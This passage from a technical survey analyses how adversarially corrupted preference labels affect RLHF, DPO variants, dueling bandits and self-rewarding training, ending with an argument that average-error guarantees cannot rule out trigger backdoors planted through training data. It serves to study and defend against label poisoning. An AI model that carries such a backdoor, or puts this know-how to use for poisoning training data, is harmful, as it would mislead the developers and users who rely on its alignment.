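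σ√α / (1 − discount factor).

Here σ² bounds the variance of the uncorrupted rewards, and the discount factor sets how much future rewards count. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, had already proved a limit of the same order for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. Their upper bound on the squared error is of order α, which matches this limit because it implies an error of order √α.

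This √α comes from rare, very large rewards. Poor coverage is not the cause, because the 2026 limit holds even if the learner observes every action in every state at each step. Suppose honest rewards have a standard deviation of at most 1 and α = 0.01. In one world, every honest reward is 0 and the adversary inserts a reward of 10 in 1% of cases. In another, about 1% of the honest rewards really are 10 and the adversary hides some of them by inserting zeros. Both worlds can produce the same observations, but the true average reward is 0 in the first and about 0.1, or √α, in the second.

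This construction fails for preference labels because they can only be 0 or 1. Changing 1% of the labels on a pair moves the observed share by at most 0.01. If the true gap is bounded and the pair has enough labels, the error in the estimated gap is then of order α times the curvature factor. Restricting labels to 0 and 1 also rules out a stronger attack from Maity and Mitra's 2025 paper. They show that an adversary can make ordinary temporal-difference learning, a standard method for evaluating policies, converge to any value by choosing large enough false rewards, however small α is.

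Results for numerical rewards can also be linear in α when the honest noise has thin tails, as in the robust regression theorem that Nika and colleagues use under uniform coverage. The √α limit applies to the wider class of rewards for which only the variance is bounded. This limit disappears if honest rewards contain no noise, because the median then recovers each reward exactly as long as fewer than half of the observations are false. The median is less useful for preference labels because it gives only the majority choice, not the size of the reward gap.

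The α^(1/4) rate is the easiest to improve, since it comes from estimating slopes from inaccurate values rather than from a known limit on what can be learned from the data. Improving on √α for preference labels would require a method that uses the labels' limited range without needing data covering every direction. Proving that no such method exists would require an attack that exploits missing coverage, since an adversary cannot encode a large reward in a yes-or-no label.

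## Guarantees for direct preference optimization under adversarial labels

Pessimistic RLHF protects the policy by comparing many reward functions that fit the data. DPO has no such step, because it fits response probabilities directly to the labels. DPO's guarantees depend on how far false labels can move the fitted policy and on how well the data cover the responses this policy might give.

### The bound for rDPO

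Zhou and colleagues, in their unified analysis, prove a bound for rDPO, the version of DPO that corrects for random label flips, under strong label contamination. The policy is log-linear with d features, and B bounds the length of its parameter vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap against the policy that maximises the penalised objective is at most a constant times

(B√κ_Π/γ) · ( √α + √((d + log(1/δ))/n) / (1 − 2η) ).

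Here κ_Π measures coverage. The regression behind DPO estimates β times the policy's shift from the reference, so 1/γ = 2 + e^(βB) + e^(−βB). The formula assumes that the adversary acts before the random flips, and it omits a regularisation term of the same order as the sampling error. When η = 0, rDPO is ordinary DPO, so the bound also applies to DPO.

The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, but the √α term does not depend on n. That term reflects an adversary who falsifies every label about one direction. With d = 100, α = 0.01 and no random flips, the two terms are about equal at 10,000 pairs. Collecting a hundred times as many pairs lowers their sum only from 0.2 to 0.11.

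A small β makes the bound hard to use. If the reference parameter also has length at most B, two responses to the same prompt can differ in reward by at most 4βB. Since 1/γ is at least 4, the corruption term exceeds that range unless α is below β²/κ_Π, ignoring constants. With β = 0.1, this threshold is at most 1%.

For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues instead bound how far the learned policy can be from the one plain DPO would learn from clean labels. They divide their bound on the gradient error by μ, the smallest curvature of the training loss, to bound the parameter error. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most half the square of the parameter-error bound. The result holds at every training step as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region, and assumes no model of how the clean labels arose.

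However, μ is tiny in high dimensions. Suppose all feature differences have length 1, with d = 384, β = 1 and 30% of the labels flipped. Then μ is at most 0.00065 and the closed-form gradient bound is 1.03, so the parameter bound is at least about 1,580 and the KL bound exceeds a million. In the paper's Reddit experiment, which also had 384 features and 30% flips, every version of Trim-K ended at a divergence below 0.4.

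### Why DPO needs data on every policy

The bound for pessimistic RLHF contains κ†, the relative condition number of the comparison policy alone, whereas the bound for DPO contains κ_Π, the largest such number for any policy in the class, computed from pairs of that policy's own responses. Zhou and colleagues need κ_Π because their proof bounds the gap by how much the learned policy's response probabilities differ from the optimal ones. That difference depends on how much the features vary under some policy between the two. The learned policy is not known in advance, so the data must cover every policy in the class.

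In the earlier example, the plain, corrected and embellished answers had true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. An adversary falsified the 1% of labels that concerned the embellished answer, and the fitted rewards were 0, 1 and 2. For a policy that always gives the corrected answer, κ† is 1.01, but κ_Π is about 50 on the same data because the class includes policies that often give the embellished answer.

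The pessimistic policy gave the corrected answer, but DPO follows the false rewards. Suppose the reference model gives the embellished answer 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, a DPO policy that has learned the false rewards gives the embellished answer 99.8% of the time. Increasing the penalty to β = 1 reduces this to 4%, but the policy still gives the plain answer 26% of the time.

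### Adding a chi-squared penalty

SquareχPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Square χPO*, adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO and replaces the log loss with a square loss. The penalty comes from χPO, a method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Write u for the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). The implicit reward in DPO is β log u, whereas in χPO it is

β(u + log u).

The extra u comes from adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty in the training objective. This divergence is the average of (u − 1)/2 over the policy's responses, so it rises steeply when a policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference model. With β = 0.1, DPO makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference model does if its reward is 0.46 higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same. χPO requires a difference of 10.4.

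With the false rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the same reference probabilities, χPO gives the embellished answer 10% of the time and the corrected answer 90%. The penalty acts as pessimism without a confidence set, because it is heaviest on responses that are rare in the data. This works only if the pairs come from the reference model and the adversary's favoured response is rare there. If the reference model gave each answer a third of the time, χPO would also give the embellished answer more than 99% of the time.

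*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also derives a bound that requires the data to cover only one policy. Its method uses an ensemble of policies to estimate how much better each response is than the average response in the data. The bound holds if these estimates never exceed the true values, but false labels in favour of one response could violate this condition.

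### A square loss on probabilities

Let p be the policy's predicted probability that an annotator prefers a¹, and let y be the label. Without privacy noise, SquareχPO minimises the sum of

(p − y)²

over the pairs. Forecasters call this measure the Brier score. The table compares it with the log loss. "Push" is the strength with which a label moves the margin.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Log loss | Square loss | Push, log loss | Push, square loss |
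|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

A false label that contradicts a confident prediction adds at most 1 to the square loss and barely changes the model. A correct label also barely changes a model that is confidently wrong, which happens with the exact likelihood loss for random flips too. Unlike the bounded loss σ(−z), the square loss is lowest on average when the model predicts the true preference probability, so clean data still give the right reward gap.

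Limiting how much each label can add to the loss does not stop an adversary who controls enough labels on one pair. When many labels concern the same pair, both losses are lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the observed share of votes, so the four reversed topics in the ten-topic dataset would stay reversed. The losses can give different results only when one policy has to fit many pairs that it cannot match separately.

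SquareχPO and χPO also clip the implicit reward gap to [−2R, 2R], where R bounds the true reward. Clipping alone limits the log loss to log(1 + e^(2R)), which is about 2.1 for R = 1 and 10 for R = 5. Even so, *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) describes a guarantee for the log loss under Huber contamination as an open problem for general policy classes. The rDPO proof avoids this difficulty because, in a log-linear model, changing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector.

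### The guarantee for general policy classes

The theorem in *Square χPO* applies to any finite policy class Π, including one made up of neural networks. Write c for the usual noise factor 1/(1 − 2η), or (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) for privacy noise. Under Huber contamination that occurs before the privacy noise, the suboptimality gap against π† is at most a constant times

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C† · ( c√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ).

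The coverage term C† is the average of π†(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) over responses drawn from π†, so π_ref only has to cover the comparison policy π†. For log-linear policies, log|Π| becomes roughly d.

Besides the contamination model, the proof assumes that the policy class contains the policy that maximises the true reward minus both penalties, that no policy in the class has an implicit reward gap larger than V, and that both responses in each pair come from the reference model. The developer also has to choose β well. In the proof by Zhou and colleagues, the right β depends on C† and on the estimation error, which includes α, so a developer could not compute it from the data alone.

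The factor e^(2R) arises for the same reason as the curvature factor in the linear results. With the clip at 2R, the factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. Without the clip, the exponent would depend on V, which can be much larger than R.

For R = V = 1, C† = 2 and α = 0.01, the corruption part of the bound is 1.04, ignoring constants. No policy can have a gap larger than 1 in this case, so the bound gives no information.

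Weng and colleagues prove a better bound for the same algorithm, with α in place of √α, which lowers the figure to 0.10. The bound improves because an adversary cannot target particular pairs under Huber contamination. Each pair receives a bad label with probability α, so the preference probability on any pair moves by at most α, and the root-mean-square error from corruption is of order α. Under strong contamination, an adversary could concentrate the same number of bad labels on a few pairs, so this argument does not remove the √α from the rDPO bound.

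SquareχPO thus achieves a linear dependence on α under Huber contamination while requiring the data to cover only one policy. RLHF has the same dependence under uniform coverage. Weng and colleagues argue that no method can improve on this order, based on lower bounds for bandit problems, in which the learner sees numerical rewards.

They also show that the exact likelihood loss reaches the 1/√n rate, with the factor c, when random flips are the only corruption. That rate therefore does not require rDPO's unbiased loss.

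### Preferences that form a cycle

All these results assume that every response has a reward. Suppose that annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed answer to one with examples, and the answer with examples to the short one, each time by 70 to 30. No rewards can produce this cycle, because each answer would need a higher reward than itself.

Zhou and colleagues extend SquareχPO to such cases. The goal becomes a minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. In the cycle, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins 50% of comparisons against every rival. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this goal, and equals 4w − 2, where w is its strongest rival's win rate against it. The gap is 0 for the equal mixture and 0.8 for a policy that always gives the same answer.

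The algorithm has two stages:

1. Fit a function that predicts the preference between any two responses, using least squares on the labelled pairs.
2. Improve a policy by self-play on m unlabelled pairs. In each round, sample an opponent's answer from the current policy and use the fitted preference over that answer as the reward. The update penalises moving away from both the reference policy and the current one.

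The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. False labels enter only in the first stage. With 𝓛 for the class of preference functions, the duality gap is at most a constant times

C_uni · ( V·log(|Π|/δ)/√m + c√(log(|𝓛||Π|/δ)/n) + √(α·log(|Π|/δ)) ).

The factor C_uni is small only under unilateral coverage, which here means that the data cover a minimax winner paired with every possible rival. Huang and colleagues had shown that covering a single policy is not enough for general preferences.

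The corruption term grows with the size of the policy class. If log(|Π|/δ) is 100 and α = 0.01, the term is 1, while the duality gap is at most 2. Weng and colleagues' sharper regression result applies to the same least-squares step, so it should improve this bound too.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add pessimism to this game. Their policy maximises its win rate against the strongest rival under the least favourable preference function within a KL distance ρ of the estimate. If the true preferences lie within that distance, this worst-case win rate is a lower bound on the policy's true win rate. They designed the method for noisy or shifting preferences. It suits falsified labels less well because all pairs of responses share the budget ρ.

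With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs. If the estimates are near 50%, allowing for an error of 10 percentage points on every pair requires a budget ρ of about 100. That budget also allows preference functions that move more than 140 pairs from 50% to zero, so the policy must be robust to much larger errors than Huber contamination at α = 0.1 could cause.

### Privacy noise before or after the attack

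An adversary can do more damage by changing labels after privacy noise is added than before. At ε = 1, randomized response flips a label with probability 26.9%. The correction undoes this on average by counting a reported 1 as 1.58 and a reported 0 as −0.58. Changing a reported 1 to 0 therefore lowers its corrected value by 2.16, which is c at ε = 1. Changing a true label from 1 to 0 before the noise is added lowers the expected corrected value by only 1, because the noise sometimes flips the false label back.

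Suppose 73% of honest labels favour the careful answer, and the adversary reverses 10% of all labels, all of which favoured that answer. If the attack comes before the noise, the share favouring the careful answer falls to 63%, the noise lowers it to 56.0%, and the correction restores it to 63%. If the noise comes first, it lowers the share from 73% to 60.6%, the attack lowers it to 50.6%, and the correction raises it only to 51.4%. To produce an even split, the adversary must reverse 23% of the labels if the attack comes first, but only 10.6% if the noise does.

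The table gives the corruption terms at ε = 1 and α = 0.01, before multiplication by the coverage and curvature factors.

| Result | Contamination | Attack first | Noise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, Zhou and colleagues | Strong | √α = 0.10 | c√α = 0.22 |
| SquareχPO, Zhou and colleagues | Huber | √α = 0.10 | √(cα) = 0.15 |
| SquareχPO, Weng and colleagues | Huber | α = 0.010 | cα = 0.022 |

These figures come from upper bounds, and a higher upper bound does not prove that a problem is harder. For strong contamination without uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues suspect that a better proof could reduce the extra factor from c to √c. The evidence that the problem is harder is stronger for Huber contamination, where Weng and colleagues argue from the bandit lower bounds that the factor c is unavoidable.

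Results on other estimation problems agree. *On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) finds that adding noise after contamination does not increase the error from contamination in the estimation problems it studies. When contamination comes after the noise, *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) proves a lower bound proportional to α/ε. The dependence on 1/ε matches the factor c, which is close to 2/ε when ε is small.

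A developer assessing the risk needs to know whether corruption happens before or after the noise is added, although the algorithms do not need this information. Corruption comes first when an annotator lies and the software then adds noise to the label. An annotator who bypasses the software and submits a false label directly has the same power as someone who tampers with the stored labels after the noise is added.

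A trusted developer can avoid the worse order by collecting the raw labels and adding randomness only to the choice of policy. Zhou and colleagues draw a policy at random, giving higher probability to policies that fit the data better. Changing one pair changes the total square loss by at most 4, so a little randomness is enough to hide any one person's data. The errors from privacy and corruption then add up. However, the random draw is computationally impractical for large policy classes.

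### Experiments with GPT2-large

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods from both papers on GPT2-large with the synthetic financial dataset introduced earlier. They used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to compare each policy's answers to about 170 test prompts with those of the model before preference training.

With privacy noise alone, rDPO had a win rate of 59.0% at ε = 0.1 and 65.8% at ε = 0.5, against 55.4% and 60.4% for DPO. The next table gives win rates in per cent when the researchers also corrupted a tenth of the labels. All figures are averages over five runs.

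| Method | ε | Attack first | Noise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 1 | 69.6 | 65.4 |
| rDPO | 0.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| χPO | 0.5 | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| SquareχPO | 0.5 | 67.0 | 60.0 |

Every method did worse when the noise came first. For rDPO, the difference between the two orders is 3.4 standard errors at ε = 0.5 but only 1.3 at ε = 1, so the data do not establish Zhou and colleagues' claim that the difference widens as ε falls.

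The evidence for SquareχPO over χPO is weaker. The two perform almost equally when privacy noise is added before the attack. When the attack comes first, SquareχPO leads by 2.8 points, which is about one standard error if the paper's printed spreads of 0.02 to 0.05 are fractions. The original χPO also has no correction for privacy noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the square loss.

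The corruption in these experiments was also milder than the theorems allow, because the researchers chose the corrupted pairs at random. The order of corruption and privacy noise therefore only changes how many labels end up wrong. At ε = 0.5, 40.2% of the final labels are wrong if the corruption comes first and 44.0% if the noise does. After correction for the known privacy noise, these shares correspond to flip rates of 10% and 25%. The extra random errors alone would be expected to lower the win rate in the second case, even without an adversary who selects which labels to reverse.

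## Corrupted labels in repeated and self-labelled training

The guarantees so far assume that the dataset exists before training starts. Many developers instead train in rounds. In iterative DPO, the current model writes pairs of responses, people or a model label them, and DPO produces an updated model that starts the next round. A labelling error in one round changes which responses the next round compares and which reference policy DPO uses. If the model labels its own responses, the error also changes the next round's labels.

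When each round of DPO takes the previous policy as its reference, the shifts caused by corrupted labels add up. Suppose an attacker has turned a 73 to 27 label split in favour of the better answer into 49 to 51. If the initial reference model gives each answer half the time and β = 0.1, one round lowers the better answer's share to 40%. After four more rounds with equally corrupted labels, the share is 12% if the reference is updated each round, but would still be 40% with a fixed reference.

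Label errors also affect which responses are compared in later rounds. In the three-answer example, false labels led DPO to give the embellished answer 99.8% of the time. If that policy writes both responses in 10,000 new pairs, only about 40 pairs compare the embellished answer with a different one. Honest annotators can correct the mistake only through the labels on those pairs, and an attacker can cancel their effect by flipping fewer than 20 labels, less than 0.2% of the dataset.

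### A simple recursion

The following recursion is an illustration, not a result about DPO. Let e_t be the share of wrong labels in round t, and suppose that

e_{t+1} = b + a·e_t.

The fresh error b would occur even after a perfect round, and the carry-over a is the fraction of the current error that reappears in the next round. If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), and its distance from that value is multiplied by a each round. With b = 0.05 and a = 0.6, the error settles at 0.125. The table uses b = 0.05 throughout.

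| Starting error | a | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 8% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 23% | 18.8% | 16.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | Keeps growing |
| 5% | 1.2 | 11% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 49.6% | Keeps growing |

In the second row, repeated training reduces a large initial error. The carry-over also determines how long the effect of a single attack lasts. At a = 0.6, ten extra points of error in one round add 6 points to the next and 3.6 to the one after. At a = 1, all ten points remain in every later round.

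Labels from outside the model lower the carry-over a. If a is 1.2 when the model labels every pair, it falls to 0.6 when half of the pairs are labelled by people whose errors do not depend on the model. Retraining from the original base model each round should also lower a, because the new model does not inherit the previous one's parameters. Carry-over is likely to be high when the same model writes and judges the answers, especially if it has to choose between two that are almost equally good.

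### Fresh labels under a corruption budget

The theory of contextual dueling bandits covers training in which outside labels keep arriving. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a prompt, picks two responses and receives one label. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see the pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, with at most C flips in total. Regret adds up, over all rounds, how far the rewards of the two chosen responses fall short of the best available reward. For rewards that are linear in d known features, they prove a regret of order

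d√T/γ + dC/γ,

up to logarithmic factors.

Under this bound, each flip adds about d/γ to the total regret however long training continues, so errors do not compound. Over a million rounds, 1,000 flips add no more regret than chance error does. An adversary who flips a constant share α of the labels has a budget of αT flips, so the bound on the average regret per round tends to dα/γ instead of zero. The single-round RLHF bound α/(γξ) is of the same order when coverage is the best possible, ξ = 1/d. The bandit learner needs no coverage assumption because it chooses which pairs to compare.

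Unlike a pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset, the algorithm of Di and colleagues chooses pairs optimistically, adding a bonus for uncertain ones since the next labels can correct a wrong guess. This exploration also helps the adversary, because a false label has the most influence where there are few other labels.

### How uncertainty weighting limits a flip

The remedy is to give uncertain comparisons less weight. Let x be the feature difference of the new pair and

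Σ = λI + γ · (sum of w_i x_i x_iᵀ over earlier pairs),

where w_i is the weight of pair i and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty of the new pair is u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), which is large when earlier pairs contain little information about the direction of x. The pair's weight is min{1, w₀/u} for a threshold w₀. The table takes λ = 1, γ = 0.2, w₀ = 0.1 and a feature difference of length 1.

| Total weight of earlier pairs in this direction | Uncertainty u | Weight | Influence of one label, u × weight |
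|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The proof of the regret bound follows from this limit on influence:

1. Each flip shifts the estimating equation by at most w₀, measured relative to Σ, so C flips shift it by at most Cw₀.
2. Setting w₀ = √d/(C√γ) makes this total √(d/γ), the same order as the chance error. The radius of the confidence set around the estimate therefore does not grow with C.
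3. The regret in one round is at most twice that radius times u.
4. Over the rounds with full weight, these amounts add up to order d√T/γ.
5. In the other rounds, u equals wu²/w₀. The sum of γwu² over all rounds is of order d, so these rounds contribute order dC/γ.

Unlike in small-loss selection, the learner fixes the weight before the label arrives, so an adversary cannot make an honest label look suspicious by shifting the fit. But honest labels on rare subjects also lose weight, so the model learns those subjects more slowly.

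*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that an unweighted algorithm that treats all feedback as ideal can have suboptimal regret. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat the order of their bound when the preference curve has slope γ everywhere. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret of order d·max{√T, T^ρ}, where the exponent ρ describes the level of imperfection. This bound holds even when ρ is known.

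For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues replace the factor 1/γ in the first term with B^1.5. Their feature differences can have length 2, so at B = 5 the factor falls from about 22,000 to about 11. But the new bound also contains a constant of order d²B²/γ². If we ignore other constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about 3 × 10^11 · d² rounds. The corruption term keeps 1/γ because the adversary can wait for rounds where the curve is flat.

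### Budgets, delays and rare outcomes

To choose w₀, the developer must assume an upper limit C̄ on the number of flips C. If the adversary makes no more than C̄ flips, the regret bound holds with C̄ in place of C. If it makes more, the guarantee fails and regret can grow in proportion to T. Setting C̄ to √T does not change the order of the bound, but over a million rounds that allows for flips in only 0.1% of the labels. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data cannot also guarantee sublinear regret at higher levels of corruption.

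Labels may also arrive after the model has changed. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, proves a regret bound of order d(√T + C + D), treating the curvature factor as a constant. C is the corruption term. D is the delay term, which equals the mean delay if delays are random and the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. If a million labels each arrive 1,000 rounds late, D is 1,000 for random delays and about 32,000 for adversarial ones. Oh describes the combined effect of delay and corruption as multiplicative, but the bound adds the two terms.

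Corruption is more expensive when a developer cares about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its average reward over the worst share τ of outcomes. Their bound for K episodes, with one label each, has the order

(d/γ)√(K/τ) + dC/(γτ).

At τ = 0.05, the chance term is about 4.5 times as large as for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. This is because an outcome in the worst 5% can count 20 times as much as in the ordinary average, and an adversary can concentrate the flips on such outcomes. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting consistently lowered the regret of Ni and Lai's algorithm.

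The regret bounds of Di and colleagues, Oh, and Ni and Lai all assume that rewards are linear in features that stay fixed during training, and that the learner can update in every round, so they do not cover a language model trained with a few rounds of DPO on thousands of labels each.

### When a model rewards its own answers

Without outside labels, the model has to correct its own labelling errors. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one language model writes several answers to each prompt and then uses a judging prompt to score them. DPO trains the model on preference pairs built from these scores, and the cycle repeats.

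Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward of an answer is its log-probability under the current model. Let m_t be the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model in round t gives to its own most likely answer. They derive

m_T ≤ U + q^T(m_0 − U),

where q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), n is the number of pairs per round, and U is the value that m approaches. The number c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top answer on any prompt in any round. This bound has the same form as the solution of the recursion, with q in place of a.

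However, m measures confidence, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has the best possible value, m = 1. Fu and colleagues present the result as the reason that training recovers from a poor start, but in their main theorem extra rounds can at most halve the error bound. Since c includes the starting model, m_0 cannot exceed 1/c, so the part of the bound that depends on the starting model is never larger than the part that remains after infinitely many rounds.

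When this kind of self-reward uses the current model as the reference and β = 1, each update squares the answer probabilities and rescales them. If the model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. If the leading answer is correct on 80% of such prompts, the share of wrong answers falls from 44% to 22%. But on the other 20% of prompts, the model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, and more rounds of the same training cannot correct it.

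Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. In the worst case, the updated model has a chance of order √(m_0/n) of giving its top answer a probability of at most one half, ignoring the size of the model class. If the starting model spreads its probability over 10,000 answers, 10,000 pairs are therefore too few for reliable improvement.

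### Two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO can judge an answer either by responding to a judging prompt or through the implicit reward computed from its probabilities. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for three self-rewarding rounds and measured how often the two judgements disagreed.

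| Round | Disagreement on the previous round's pairs | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

If one answer in every pair is better, at least one judge is wrong whenever the two disagree. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least their disagreement rate of about 50%, which means an average of at least about 25% per judge. The table does not show that errors compound, because disagreement on new pairs rises by only three points and could rise even while one judge improves.

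On old pairs, the implicit reward usually matches the labels the model was trained on. Zhou, Guo and colleagues suggest that the prompted judge had improved and was now contradicting incorrect labels. If so, and if the improved judge errs on 10% of pairs, about 40% of the old labels must have been wrong for it to disagree this often.

SCIR runs DPO only on pairs where its two judges agree, and adds a loss that trains the judges to agree more often. Agreement is informative if the judges err independently. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs would then agree on 68% of pairs and be wrong on only 5.9% of those. If both favour long answers, the filter keeps their shared mistakes, so SCIR also penalises length. Because the added loss makes the judges more alike, their later agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. In experiments, SCIR improved the length-controlled win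 rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 14% and outperformed the other self-rewarding methods tested, but there is no proof that it reduces label error.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous round's. If the consistency between the two rankings is κ, the loss gives weight κ to the model's own label and 1 − κ to the opposite one. This is the cDPO loss with η = 1 − κ. The method limits overconfidence when two answers are about equally good, but it cannot detect a mistake the model makes in every round.

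Wang, He and colleagues report that the gains of 7-billion-parameter models can shrink after several rounds of training, and attribute this to accumulated bias in the rewards. They prove that alternating between labelling and training converges. However, it can converge to wrong preferences, because the labelling step picks whichever label is more likely under the current model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another response, called Meta-Rewarding. This method trains the model's judging as well as its answers, because a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking.

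A small set of human labels can give the process a better start. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) begins with a human-labelled seed dataset. In each round, the latest model labels responses to new prompts, and the method then refines labels that look noisy. The model used to find noisy labels is derived from the one that made them, so both are likely to miss the same errors. The method therefore imitates the predictions of a more strongly aligned model, but this adds no new human judgements. If the seed labels are wrong on a topic, later rounds are not guaranteed to correct them.

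### Relabelling that corrects errors

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from if the labels' errors are irregular and the correct pattern is easier to learn. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) study one relabelling step, in which a weak model labels the data for a stronger one. They prove that the strong model's root-mean-square reward error is at most the weak model's error plus the root-mean-square difference between the two models' rewards. This limits how much worse the strong model can be than the weak one, but it cannot show that the strong model is better, because the bound is never below the weak model's error. In their experiments, the strong model was confidently wrong on some pairs where the weak model was unsure, which an average error rate would not show.

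Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, provide the clearest evidence that repeated relabelling can reduce error. They refine example answers for supervised fine-tuning, not preference labels. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the dataset in half and train one model on each half.
2. Let each model propose new answers for the half it did not see, so that it cannot repeat memorised mistakes.
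3. Ask an unreliable annotator to compare each proposal with the existing answer, and replace at most 15% of the answers, starting with the most confident choices.
4. Retrain from the original base model on the updated dataset.

In the main experiments, small language models wrote the initial answers and made the comparisons. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and safe instruction following, and the trained models had 7 or 70 billion parameters. The dataset's accuracy rose steadily over the rounds, and the resulting models outperformed those trained with repeated DPO. With the same unreliable supervision, DPO gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. A light penalty let the model overfit the wrong comparisons, while a heavy penalty prevented the large changes the model needed. DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always correct.

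Refinement needed the annotators' comparisons. Performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced answers with the model's proposals without asking an annotator. A two-round trial with 1,000 instructions and human workers under time pressure gave similar results. Refinement kept improving the model, while DPO with a light penalty improved it quickly and then levelled off. The workers accepted fewer proposals in the second round, which suggests that the gains shrink.

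This evidence is experimental, but a simple calculation shows how unreliable comparisons can correct errors. Suppose a share r of the proposals is correct, and the annotator picks the correct answer with probability v when exactly one of the two is correct. If errors are independent and every answer receives a proposal, the recursion holds with

b = (1 − v)(1 − r) and a = 1 − vr − (1 − v)(1 − r).

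With r = 0.6 and v = 0.7, b is 0.12 and a is 0.46. An initial error of 40% falls to 30%, 26% and 24% over three rounds and eventually settles at 22%. The dataset ends up more accurate than both the proposals, which are wrong 40% of the time, and the annotator, who errs on 30% of decisive comparisons. Each round adds information because the annotator makes a new judgement. If the same mistakes recur in every round, the improvement stops earlier.

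Ye and colleagues argue that accuracy rises as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. However, the proposals must also be good enough. If 60% of the existing answers and 50% of the proposals are correct, an annotator with v = 0.55 lowers the dataset's accuracy by 2.5 points.

No theorem covers label refinement or repeated DPO when an adversary chooses which comparisons to falsify. In the same calculation, an adversary who gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of the comparisons lowers v from 0.7 to 0.63, and the error settles at 28% instead of 22%. If the adversary controls every comparison on one of ten topics, v is zero on that topic and the error there rises from 40% to 64%, 78%, 87% and eventually 100%, although the carry-over is only 0.6. The average error across all ten topics settles at 30%, so a developer who tracks only the average would see the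 dataset improve.

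## Why guarantees on average error still permit trigger backdoors

An attacker can plant a trigger backdoor through the training data, so that the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. A policy with such a backdoor can still satisfy the earlier sections' bounds on the suboptimality gap, because they limit only average error. That average can be low even if the policy fails completely on one topic in ten, and a trigger that appears in one prompt in ten thousand affects it even less.

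### The argument from averages

The conclusion follows from three premises:

1. The guarantees concern an average, which Zhou and colleagues take over prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.
2. Prompts with the trigger make up a tiny share q of that distribution.
3. Rewards are bounded, so the loss on one prompt is at most the distance between the highest and lowest reward.

A policy can match the comparison policy π† on ordinary prompts and fail completely on triggered ones. If a fraction q of prompts are triggered, its gap is at most q times the reward range, which is 0.0002 for q = 0.0001 and rewards between −1 and 1. If an adversary controls a share α = 0.005 of the labels, the corruption term √α is 0.07, and the curvature factor multiplies it by at least 4. The bound is therefore at least 0.28, more than a thousand times too large to exclude this policy.

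A sharper proof would not change the conclusion. Under uniform coverage the corruption term is of order α, which no method can improve on, and α = 0.005 is still 25 times the loss from the backdoor. Even with clean data and only d = 100 features, the chance error √(d/n) would fall below the backdoor's loss of 0.0002 only after 2.5 billion pairs.

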